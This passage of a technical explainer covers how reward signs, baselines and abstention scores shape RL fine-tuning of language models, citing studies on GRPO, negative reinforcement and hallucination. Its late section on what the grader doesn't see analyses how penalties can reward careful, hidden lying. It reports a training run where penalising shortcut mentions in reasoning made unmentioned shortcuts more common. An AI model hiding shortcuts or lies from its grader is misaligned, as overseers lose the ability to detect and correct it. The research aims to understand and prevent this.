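If people can compare fragments of any length, the data determine the reward of every possible step exactly, including where zero lies, because one of the fragments can be empty. An empty fragment has a return of 0 by definition, so the probability that people prefer a single step to an empty fragment depends only on that step's reward. With the formula above, a step that people choose over an empty fragment 73% of the time has a reward of 1, and one that they choose half the time has a reward of 0.

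Exact recovery relies on people making mistakes. If they always chose the better fragment, the data would still show whether each step's reward was positive or negative, but not how large it was. Skalse and colleagues caution that real choices are unlikely to follow the assumed formula perfectly and that real datasets are finite. Still, the result suggests that letting annotators compare the cut-off answer with the complete ones, rather than assigning it a fixed score, could be a practical remedy for the length-limit example.

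### Choosing a zero afterwards

The comparisons don't supply a zero, so developers often impose one. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* describes the usual procedure as including normalising the reward model's outputs for stability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends subtracting a running average of the scores, among other fixes for Bradley–Terry reward models.

Subtracting a single running average removes only the level that all prompts share. The table compares this with subtracting each prompt's own average, using the easy and hard prompts from before, whose four scores average −1.25.

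| Answer | Raw score | Minus the overall average | Minus the prompt's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, better answer | 5 | 6.25 | 0.5 |
| Easy prompt, worse answer | 4 | 5.25 | −0.5 |
| Hard prompt, better answer | −6 | −4.75 | 1 |
| Hard prompt, worse answer | −8 | −6.75 | −1 |

If only the overall average is subtracted, an update would still reinforce both answers to the easy prompt and suppress both answers to the hard one. Subtracting each prompt's own average, as a group-mean baseline does, also removes the prompt's constant. The better answer to the hard prompt then gets a positive score, even if annotators disliked both answers.

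## What successes and failures each teach a language model

A program can check some answers without a human judge, such as whether the solution to a maths problem matches the known result or whether code passes its tests. The check has only two outcomes, and the developer has to choose a reward for each. According to *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026), a right answer typically scores 1 and a wrong one either 0 or −1.

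### Scoring a group of answers

Most developers who train on such scores use GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or one of its variants. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, often eight. The algorithm scores each answer, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the advantage of every token in that answer. The update makes those tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

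Suppose two of the eight answers are right. The table gives the advantages of a wrong and a right answer under three scoring schemes.

| Scores (wrong, right) | Group average | After subtracting the average | After also dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0.25 | −0.25, +0.75 | −0.58, +1.73 |
| −1, +1 | −0.5 | −0.5, +1.5 | −0.58, +1.73 |
| −1, 0 | −0.75 | −0.25, +0.75 | −0.58, +1.73 |

Without centring, the first scheme would only reinforce the two right answers, and the third would only penalise the six wrong ones. Subtracting the average removes this difference, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the remaining difference in scale. This works only because each scheme has just two scores. If the model could also decline to answer and receive a third score, the size of the penalty for a wrong answer would matter again.

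Centring also gives the right and wrong answers in a group equal total weight. The two right answers have a total weight of 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 towards raising their probability, and the six wrong ones have 6 × 0.25 = 1.5 towards lowering theirs. Each right answer therefore gets more weight when fewer answers in the group are right.

If all eight answers are wrong, every score equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This is true whether a wrong answer scores 0 or −1. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will get all eight answers wrong in 66% of groups (0.95⁸). The model also learns nothing from groups with only right answers, which become more common as training succeeds. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, replaces both kinds of group with new samples.

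Another variant, Dr. GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. That division enlarges the advantages most when nearly all the answers in a group get the same reward. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) measured this in a simulation with 6,000 prompts. Prompts with a success rate below 10% or above 90% received 17.0% of the total update under GRPO and 14.3% under Dr. GRPO.

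### Learning from one kind of answer

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested what positive and negative rewards each contribute. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, on 7,500 problems, scoring right answers +1 and wrong answers −1. One version learned only from its right answers and another only from its wrong ones.

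They then drew 256 answers to each test problem and estimated pass@k, the percentage of problems for which at least one of k answers is right. MATH, AIME 2025 and AMC23 are sets of competition problems.

| Training | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME, 1 try | AIME, 256 tries | AMC23, 1 try | AMC23, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
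| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Both, PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| Both, GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Both, successes × 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

The model that learned only from failures did almost as well on one try as those trained with PPO and GRPO, although no update reinforced a right answer. With 256 tries, it matched or beat the untrained model on all three tests. The model that learned only from successes did worse than the untrained model on all three with the same number of tries, so it could no longer solve some problems that the original solved occasionally. The MATH figures are the most reliable, while AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gap between 53.3 and 50.0 amounts to one problem.

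A second model, Qwen3-4B, can reason at length before answering, but Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it with this mode switched off. After training only on failures, it solved 94.0% of the MATH problems on one try, close to the 94.5% it reached with the mode switched on. Training with GRPO worked about as well, but training only on successes made the model worse.

In theory, training on successes only and training on failures only have the same objective. The probabilities of all right answers and all wrong answers to a problem add up to 1, so raising the first total is the same as lowering the second. With scores of 0 and 1, a baseline of b gives each success a weight of 1 − b and each failure a weight of −b. Setting b = 0 trains on successes only, setting b = 1 trains on failures only, and the version in the last row has the same proportions as b = 0.91. As long as the model learns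 from answers it has just written, the average update is the same for all of them. The differences must come from the learning process, because the model learns from only eight answers per problem and uses each batch for several updates. Training on successes only is an extreme case of the committal updates described earlier, since it reinforces whichever right answers the model happens to sample.

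### Why penalties can preserve diversity

Zhu and colleagues explain the difference using single tokens. At each position, the model picks a token with a softmax policy, as in the bandits. Suppose it is choosing the first step of a solution, where steps X and Y both lead to a right answer and step Z is a mistake. The table shows the probabilities after one REINFORCE update with a step size of 1.

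| Update | X (valid) | Y (valid) | Z (mistake) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Samples X, reward +1 | 68% | 18% | 14% |
| Samples Z, reward −1 | 62% | 31% | 7% |

Rewarding X takes probability from Y, although Y is just as good, and the model may eventually stop trying Y. Penalising Z raises the scores of X and Y in proportion to their current probabilities, so both remain available. (Zhu and colleagues' version also multiplies each update by the probability of the sampled token, which changes its size but not its direction.)

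Two other properties limit the damage that penalties can do. First, most of a wrong solution is ordinary words and correct grammar, and the model gives these tokens probabilities near 100%. The update to a sampled token's score is proportional to 1 − π, where π is the token's probability, so their scores hardly change. Second, once the model stops making mistakes on a problem, training on failures stops changing its answers to that problem.

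Zhu and colleagues also tracked entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible tokens. Entropy dropped quickly when the model learned only from successes and stayed near its original level when the model learned only from failures. With PPO and GRPO, entropy was between these two levels.

This account depends on the model already having good alternatives. If X were also a mistake, penalising Z would mainly strengthen X, which is the problem Mei and Osband identified in bandits.

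### Where later studies disagree

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models and concluded that training needs both successes and failures. On the Qwen maths model, training only on failures did no better than DAPO, which uses both, when the model was given 32 tries. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to reason from a larger model's answers, training on only successes or only failures reduced performance.

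The third model, Qwen3-8B-Base, began guessing answers without working them out when it learned only from successes. When it learned only from failures, its score fluctuated without steady progress and it eventually produced garbled text. Tang and colleagues explain that repeated penalties kept moving probability away from likely tokens until irrelevant ones became common. Zhu and colleagues had recommended their own method, which reduces the weight of successes to a tenth, for models with strong existing knowledge.

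Tang and colleagues also multiplied the advantages of right or wrong answers by factors from 0.2 to 5 on the Qwen maths model. The ratio between the two weights mattered more than their size. The model did best on new problems when successes had half the weight of failures, so both groups' results on this model favoured giving failures more weight, though to different degrees.

Tang and colleagues also changed the weights of likely and unlikely tokens separately. The table shows how strengthening each kind of update affects entropy.

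| Update | Likely token | Unlikely token |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, in a right answer | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Penalty, in a wrong answer | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

The sign of an update doesn't determine its effect on diversity. Rewarding an unlikely token can increase diversity by promoting a rare option. Penalties preserved diversity in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, but they can reduce it if they fall mainly on tokens that were already rare, because they remove those options.

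Plyusov and colleagues put the loss of diversity down to the size of the group. If μ is the chance that an answer is right, and τ is the chance that it is one particular rare kind of right answer, then a group of N answers has a probability of

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

of containing both right and wrong answers but none of the rare kind. Such a group changes the model and can take probability from the rare solution. With μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.02, this happens in 48% of groups of two, 84% of groups of eight, 52% of groups of 32 and 8% of groups of 128. Small groups often teach nothing, which protects rare solutions, and large groups usually include them. The common size of eight is close to the worst case in this example.

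Their remedy multiplies all the advantages in a group by (1 − share of right answers)^γ, where γ is a setting the developer chooses, not the discount factor. This gives less weight to easy problems, whose usual solutions the model has already mastered, without changing the balance between successes and failures. With groups of eight, it raised the average pass@256 of Qwen2.5-7B on maths tests from 64.1 to 70.3 with GRPO, and from 69.3 to 72.5 with DAPO.

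In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that penalties are safe for diversity. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 32-billion-parameter coding model on 25,000 programming problems. In one set of runs, they kept the total weight of successes fixed and varied the weight of failures. Reducing the weight of failures made entropy collapse, as Zhu and colleagues would predict. Increasing it kept entropy high and produced fast early gains, but both reward and pass@100 later declined.

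Their explanation is that correct programs resemble one another, while incorrect ones differ in many ways. Over many failures, the updates specific to each mistake largely cancel, leaving a general push against tokens that don't belong in code. The change to the model's output layer then has a rank close to 1, so it acts mostly along a single direction whatever the input. In the smaller model, up to 90% of the change caused by training was in that layer. Learning along one direction is fast at first, but it leaves the model little room to improve in other ways.

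The studies agree that rewarding successes alone narrows a model's answers, but they disagree on whether high entropy shows that a model has kept its diversity. Zhu and colleagues link high entropy to diversity, while Decugis and colleagues found no correlation between entropy and pass@100. They used different models and tasks, which may explain part of the disagreement. Decugis and colleagues propose FADE, a method that keeps the weights on successes and failures balanced while the model is exploring and emphasises failures later in training. With FADE, the 7-billion-parameter model reached its best pass@1 score 20,000 steps sooner than with the best fixed weighting.

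### When the answers come from an older model

Developers can't always train a model on answers it has just written, because running tests on code or waiting for a web task to finish can take minutes or hours. In the meantime, training continues on answers from an earlier version of the model. These answers are off-policy data, and with such data the baseline does affect the average update.

Let μ(y) now be the probability that the older model wrote answer y, and π(y) the probability under the current model. The baseline's average contribution, before the algorithm subtracts it, is

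Σ μ(y) × b × ∇ ln π(y) = b × ∇ Σ μ(y) ln π(y).

If μ and π are equal, this is zero by the argument given at the start. Otherwise, the sum on the right is the quantity that ordinary supervised training increases when it teaches a model to imitate a set of examples. The average update is therefore

average of r × ∇ ln π(y) − b × (imitation of the data).

Lowering the baseline pushes the current model toward imitating the older one, and raising it has the opposite effect. For a softmax policy, the imitation term for the score of answer y is μ(y) − π(y). Suppose the older model gave an answer 70% of the time and the current one gives it 90% of the time. The term is −0.2, so a baseline of 0.5 adds 0.1 to the update to that answer's score, which moves the current model further from the older one. A baseline of −0.5 would instead subtract 0.1 and move it back toward the older model.

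Imitation has a natural stopping point, where the two models agree. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) explain in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that penalising an answer has none, because the model can always lower its loss further by making that answer even less likely. In on-policy training, a penalised answer soon stops appearing in the data, but in a fixed dataset it is penalised again on every pass. They trained Llama 3 8B on school maths problems with scores of +1 and −1 and no baseline. The model improved at first, then collapsed, and by the end most of its solutions were not in a valid form.

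### A baseline just below the average

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, worked out where the baseline has to lie for training to be stable. With a softmax policy and old data, the score of answer y changes at a rate proportional to

μ(y) × (r(y) − b) − (r̄ − b) × π(y),

where r̄ is the average reward of the old answers. If b is below r̄, the second term acts as a brake that gets stronger as the answer becomes more likely. If b equals r̄, there is no brake. Every score then rises or falls at a constant speed forever, and the answer with the fastest-rising score takes all the probability. If b is above r̄, the second term speeds up whatever is already likely.

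Suppose an older model gave right answer A 50% of the time, right answer B 30% of the time and wrong answer C 20% of the time. If right answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0, the average reward r̄ is 0.8. The table shows the policy that training eventually reaches.

| Baseline | A (right) | B (right) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 56% | 33% | 11% |
| 0 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
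| 0.7 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With a baseline of −1, the model still partly imitates mistakes. With a baseline of 0.8, it no longer produces B, which was as good as A but less common in the data. If their rewards had differed, the model could have stopped producing the better one. Arnal and colleagues proved that with any baseline below r̄, the resulting policy is at least as good as the one that supplied the data. When each new policy supplies the next batch of data, training finds the best answer only if the baseline is low enough, but a very low baseline slows learning.

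Their experiments with language models used scores of +1 and −1, groups of eight and data that could be up to 250 updates old. The baseline was the group average plus an adjustment. All seven training runs of Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with an adjustment of 0, but the runs remained stable with −0.1. Positive adjustments caused faster collapses. They therefore recommend setting the baseline below the group average, which gives successes more weight. Decugis and colleagues list a method from the same researchers as biased towards failures, but this is true only when the adjustment is positive.

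The adjustment also changes what the model learns from a group of failures. If all eight answers score −1, the baseline is −1.1 and every answer has an advantage of +0.1. The model then slightly reinforces its older version's mistakes, because the added imitation applies to all the data.

An outside comparison in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) gave less clear results. Training with a lowered baseline averaged 48.4 over seven maths tests, compared with 46.4 for GRPO, but it did worse than GRPO on the three sets of AMC and AIME competition problems.

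In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) show that the unadjusted group average is the right baseline when each answer's reward includes the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Under the best policy described earlier, this penalty exactly cancels the differences between the answers' rewards, so every answer has the same penalised reward. The group average equals that reward, so all advantages are zero and training stays at the best policy, even with old data. Arnal and colleagues' main method had no such penalty, so this guarantee did not cover the runs that collapsed.

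Even with the penalty, the unadjusted average is reliable only if the data cover everything that any policy under consideration might write. Lowering the baseline by δ adds δ times the imitation term. Cao and colleagues interpret this as pessimism about answers missing from the data, like the caution that offline methods need. With the adjustment, training does about as well as any policy that the data cover well. In their proof, δ shrinks as the dataset grows.

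### Keeping failures under control

Lowering the baseline protects the model by giving less weight to failures, but the model then learns less from them. Le Roux and colleagues instead keep the full weight on right answers and multiply the update for each wrong answer by the ratio of its current probability to its original one, capped at 1. As the model becomes less likely to write a wrong answer, the update against that answer shrinks towards zero.

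With this safeguard, failures were more useful than successes. Le Roux and colleagues used baselines to vary the effective share of successes in two datasets, one with 10% right answers and one with 50%. In both, accuracy was highest when successes had about 10% to 20% of the weight, and it dropped markedly above 50%. This result is compatible with Arnal and colleagues' preference for successes, because nothing else in their method limits repeated penalties.

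*BAPO* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found a similar imbalance when GRPO trains on old data. Wrong answers dominated the updates, partly because models write longer answers to hard problems, so wrong answers contain more tokens. With older data, entropy fell faster and training sometimes collapsed.

Part of the cause is a limit that GRPO shares with PPO. Both methods compare a token's current probability with its probability when the answer was written, and stop rewarding the token once the ratio exceeds a bound such as 1.2. A token that started at 50% can rise to 60% before the rewards stop, but one that started at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. The limit therefore blocks many of the updates that would make rare but successful choices more likely. Both methods also stop penalizing a token once the ratio falls below a second bound, such as 0.8.

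Their method raises both bounds step by step until tokens with positive advantages supply a chosen minimum share of the update. A higher upper bound lets rare tokens from right answers gain more, and a higher lower bound ends the penalties on wrong answers sooner. The method beat GRPO at every age of data they tested. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 70.8 on AIME 2024 and 62.5 on AIME 2025.

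### How the sign affects answer length

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, report that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's right answers to a set of MATH problems averaged 3,204 tokens and its wrong answers averaged 10,436. Hard problems lead to both longer answers and more mistakes, so the gap doesn't show that length causes errors. But negative rewards may cause some of the length.

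To test this, they trained a smaller model with PPO on four problems it could never solve, so that every answer received −0.5. The loss still fell as the answers got longer. Since the reward didn't depend on length, the effect must have come from the learning process.

PPO usually passes the final reward back through the answer with a factor λ, often 0.95, that shrinks it at each earlier token. The shrinking amounts add up to about r/(1 − λ), however long the answer is. PPO then averages over the answer's T tokens, which makes the loss roughly

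−r / (T × (1 − λ)).

With r = −0.5, the loss is 0.01 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for one of 10,000. When the reward is positive, the loss is negative and is lowest for short answers. A lower loss for long answers does not by itself make a model write them, because the update changes token probabilities, not lengths. Fatemi and colleagues describe a more direct way for GRPO to lengthen answers. Penalising a finished answer also penalises the token that ended it, so the model becomes less likely to stop.

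Unlike the earlier step penalties, this negative reward arrives only once, so stopping early doesn't reduce the total penalty. Under GRPO, every answer in the groups for the same four problems would fail, so all the advantages would be zero. When Fatemi and colleagues tried GRPO on unsolvable problems, only the penalty for moving away from the starting model still influenced training, and the shortest answers became much shorter.

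*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which introduced Dr. GRPO, traces the problem to a different step, in which GRPO divides each answer's update by its number of tokens. With an advantage of +1, each token in a 100-token answer gets 0.01 and each token in a 1,000-token answer gets 0.001, so short right answers are reinforced more strongly. With an advantage of −1, long wrong answers are penalized less per token. Dr. GRPO removes this division, which several open-source versions of PPO also use.

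Fatemi and colleagues object that a longer answer also has more terms in its sum, so the division alone doesn't determine which length the update favours. Both explanations predict that failures lengthen answers and successes shorten them, and Tang and colleagues observed this when they trained models on only successes or only failures. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) tested whether the length bias could explain why performance drops when models train on only one kind of answer. The performance trends were the same with a version of GRPO that reduces the bias.

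Fatemi and colleagues recommend a second phase of training to shorten answers without an explicit length penalty. This phase uses a small set of problems that the model can solve at least occasionally, so positive rewards become common enough to favour shorter answers. The researchers report much shorter answers with the same or better accuracy.

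## What penalties teach besides avoiding the bad action

In those experiments, the model always had to give an answer. Allowing it to say "I don't know" gives the size of the penalty a new role, because the penalty now determines how sure the model should be before it answers. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −w, and abstaining 0. A model that is right with probability p can expect p − w × (1 − p) from answering, which is more than 0 when

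p > w/(1 + w).

The table gives this threshold for three penalties, and the expected score from answering at three levels of confidence.

| Penalty w | Answer if p exceeds | Expected score, p = 30% | p = 60% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | −0.6 | 0.6 |

With no penalty, even a wild guess beats abstaining. With a penalty of 3, a model that is 60% sure should abstain.

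Adding the same constant to all three scores doesn't change the threshold, because the model receives exactly one score per question. For example, adding 3 to each score in the last row gives 4 for a right answer, 3 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. No score is negative now, but the threshold is still 75%. For any scores R (right), A (abstaining) and W (wrong), with R the highest and W the lowest, the threshold is (A − W)/(R − W), and a shared constant cancels out of both differences. An examiner who deducts marks for errors and one who gives partial credit for blanks can therefore be setting the same threshold. Changing only the abstention score does change the threshold.

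### Why language models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this arithmetic to help explain why models confidently state plausible falsehoods. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

Some of these errors arise before any reward is involved. A language model first learns to imitate a large body of text, and some facts in that text, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the resulting errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

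Rewards help explain why later training doesn't remove the guesses. If a grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, then w is 0 and abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, can give some credit for admitting ignorance, though perhaps less than for a fair answer that contains a falsehood. A developer who wants high benchmark scores therefore has a reason to produce a model that guesses.

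Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in each question's instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, which is the threshold formula solved for w. A target of 90% means a penalty of 9, and a target of 75% means a penalty of 3 (the paper mistakenly prints 2). When the target is stated, one model can do best at every target by abstaining whenever its confidence is below it. Without a stated target, a model that guesses the right amount for a penalty of 1 guesses too much for a penalty of 3.

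### Training with three scores

Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives and did not train models under different scoring rules. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports training models this way, using GRPO and CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B with access to retrieved documents. Right answers scored 1 and wrong answers −1, and only the score for abstaining varied. The thresholds follow from the formula above.

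| Score for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Before training, the model answered 48.8% of the questions correctly and 43.5% incorrectly. Each increase in the score for abstaining led to more abstentions and fewer wrong answers, as the theory predicts, but the size of the effect matched the theory only in some cases. Raising the score from 0 to 0.5 replaced 6.1 points of right answers and 3.6 points of wrong ones with abstentions, so about 63% of the answers the model gave up were right, which is between the two thresholds, as predicted. When the score rose from −0.5 to 0, only 13% were right, although the theory predicts between 25% and 50%. Both percentages are imprecise because they come from net differences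 between separately trained models.

Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best score for abstaining. They judged the models by the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which also values an abstention at 0, so their measure favours that choice. If it valued an abstention at half a point, the model trained with 0.5 would score higher than the one trained with 0, at about 51.6 to 49.2.

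*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that, for several models and datasets, adjusting the abstention reward controls the trade-off between accuracy and false answers. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) adjusts the penalty instead, and suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. With a penalty of 100, the model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure.

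### Too much abstention

Under GRPO, an abstention that scores 0 has a positive advantage when wrong answers in the group outnumber right ones, and a negative advantage when the reverse is true. In effect, each group applies the 50% threshold to the model's current record on that question. That record can be a poor guide early in training, when the model hasn't yet learned to answer questions it could learn to answer.

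In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) call the result the abstention trap. They trained two models on Natural Questions, another set of factual questions, without retrieved documents. A two-score scheme gave 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, and a scheme with three fixed scores gave 1, 0 and −1.

| Model | Training | Right | Abstains | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
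| | Two scores | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| | Three fixed scores | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| | KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| | Two scores | 37.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% |
| | Three fixed scores | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |
| | KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% |

With three fixed scores, both models gave fewer right answers after training than before. Gao and colleagues found that early in training, most of the groups that affected abstention contained only wrong answers and abstentions. In a group with six wrong answers and two abstentions, the average score is −0.75, so each abstention has an advantage of +0.75. Abstentions have a positive advantage in such groups whenever their fixed score is higher than the score for a wrong answer. As the model abstains more, it samples fewer right answers that later updates could reinforce. With the smallest batches, of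 64, the model soon abstained on every question, so every score was the same and learning stopped. Similarly, the mediocre action in Mei and Osband's bandits gains probability as the policy learns to avoid a worse one.

Some of this abstention is justified. With scores of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, a model does best to abstain when it is less than 50% sure, and Qwen never got more than 37% of the questions right. Comparing methods by right answers minus wrong ones, which is what the fixed scores reward, can help separate justified abstention from a failure of learning. By this measure, Qwen did better on Natural Questions with the fixed scores than with KARL, at 6.8 to 2.1. KARL did better in the other seven comparisons that Gao and colleagues made across two models and four sets of questions. In those seven, the models trained with fixed scores were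 more cautious than their scoring rule justified.

KARL changes the score for abstaining from one group of answers to the next. A wrong answer scores −1, and abstaining scores +1 if no answer in the group is right and −1 otherwise. In the first stage of training, half the questions use scores of 1 and 0 instead, so that the model learns to answer more questions before it learns to abstain. Using those two scores for every question in the first stage eliminated abstentions, and the second stage couldn't restore them because the model no longer produced any to reinforce.

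Under this rule, a model also needs less certainty to answer rather than abstain. A model that is right 20% of the time will get at least one right answer in 83% of groups of eight attempts. In those groups, it gains nothing by abstaining instead of giving a wrong answer. This may be one reason why KARL's models gave more wrong answers than those trained with fixed scores.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also adjusts the reward for abstaining during training, using the group of answers as a sign of the model's confidence. It beat three fixed scores on only 17 of 31 datasets, though it did so without reducing accuracy.

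*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives 1 for a right answer or an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. The threshold formula then gives 100%, so a model that only maximised this score would abstain unless it was certain. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model prevents this. The best policy under that penalty, derived earlier, multiplies the starting probabilities of right answers and abstentions by the same factor. With β = 0.5, a model that started at 40% right, 50% wrong and 10% abstaining on a question would end at 70%, 12% and 18%. If it started at 90% wrong and 10% abstaining, it would end at 55% wrong and 45% abstaining. The model therefore abstains most on questions where it had no right answers to strengthen. In the experiments, a moderate penalty preserved the original accuracy, and the model abstained mainly on questions it would otherwise have got wrong.

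### What the grader doesn't see

All these schemes assume that the grader can recognise a wrong answer. When it can't, a penalty may teach the model to avoid detection instead.

Suppose an agent gains g by lying, the grader catches the lie with probability d, and the penalty for getting caught is k. Lying is then worth g − d × k, compared with 0 for honesty. With g = 1 and k = 5, a careless lie caught 90% of the time is worth −3.5 and a careful one caught 10% of the time is worth 0.5, so the best policy is to lie carefully. Raising the penalty to 20 lowers the careful lie to −1, so honesty beats it, but a lie caught only 2% of the time is still worth 0.6. The higher penalty also makes concealment more valuable, since cutting the chance of detection from 10% to 2% is worth 0.4 when the penalty is 5 and 1.6 when it is 20.

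Rewarding an agent when the grader finds no lie gives it the same reason to conceal its lies as penalizing it when the grader finds one. Suppose a lie gains the agent g and the grader detects it with probability d. With a penalty of k for a detected lie, honesty earns 0 and lying earns g − k × d. With a reward of k whenever the grader finds no lie, honesty earns k and lying earns g + k × (1 − d). Both are k higher than before, so the agent still gains just as much from making its lies harder to detect.

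*Reward Function Design* argues that a negative reward for lying looks the same to the learner as a negative reward for getting caught. It applies this argument to any reward that depends only on visible behaviour and its effects, which includes almost all the reward functions in use. It predicts that a sufficiently capable AI trained this way will come to break rules whenever it can do so unnoticed, though this prediction mainly concerns a kind of AI that nobody has built yet.

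A milder version has already occurred at Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common.

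The run was small and not part of any released model. In a similar run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in the first run. Among attempts that took a shortcut, the penalty lowered the scores of those that mentioned it, so training favoured the ones that did not. This can happen without any intention to deceive.

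### Whether rewards and penalties create different motives

Some researchers think that an agent trained with rewards also ends up with different motives from one trained with penalties, even if the two behave the same during training. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward strengthens the computations that lead to rewarded actions, and that people are wrong to think of it as the trained agent's goal. If a person presses a reward button each time an agent puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever the agent uses to recognise rubbish and pick it up. In Turner's view, this gives the agent no particular reason to care about the button.

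Turner has also argued that positive values should be more robust than prohibitions. A baby given juice learns first to drink it when it is in front of her, then to turn towards it, and later to go and look for it. Each new habit leads to situations where the earlier ones are rewarded, so the value spreads to more of her behaviour. "Don't kill" doesn't spread this way, because it applies when the agent might kill someone, and obeying it doesn't lead to anything that would strengthen it.

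One objection is that the zero point is arbitrary, because adding a constant to every reward can turn a penalty into a weaker reward without changing how the agent should trade one action off against another. Turner replies that this holds only for optimal policies. While an agent is still learning, a positive reward strengthens a tendency such as approaching juice and extends it to new situations, and a negative reward weakens it, so agents with different training histories may generalise differently. Others hold that the sign affects only the variance of the gradient. On this view, an agent that moves towards everything, but most strongly towards the best thing, would learn the same behaviour more slowly. A possible answer is that the world is too large for slow learning to finish, so an agent with a badly placed zero has to generalise from whatever behaviour happened to be reinforced.

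Turner's account of reward fits the policy-gradient update well. Reward enters the formula only as a number that scales the change in an action's probability, and the policy doesn't need to receive it as an input. Turner limits the argument to policy-gradient methods, including REINFORCE and PPO, and accepts that AIXI maximises reward by definition. The argument is less secure when it moves from actions to motives. If the rewarded goal is also the only red object, as in one of Turner's examples, reward favours reaching the goal and reaching red objects equally. The update formula doesn't show which the agent will pursue elsewhere. Turner illustrates the argument with pizza, rubbish and drugs, but reports no experiments.

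Which behavior training strengthens depends on the baseline as well as the raw sign of the reward. In Gao and colleagues' groups that contained only wrong answers and abstentions, no score was above zero, but training still strongly reinforced saying "I don't know". If positive reinforcement creates more robust values, a developer using GRPO can't get them by making all the scores positive.

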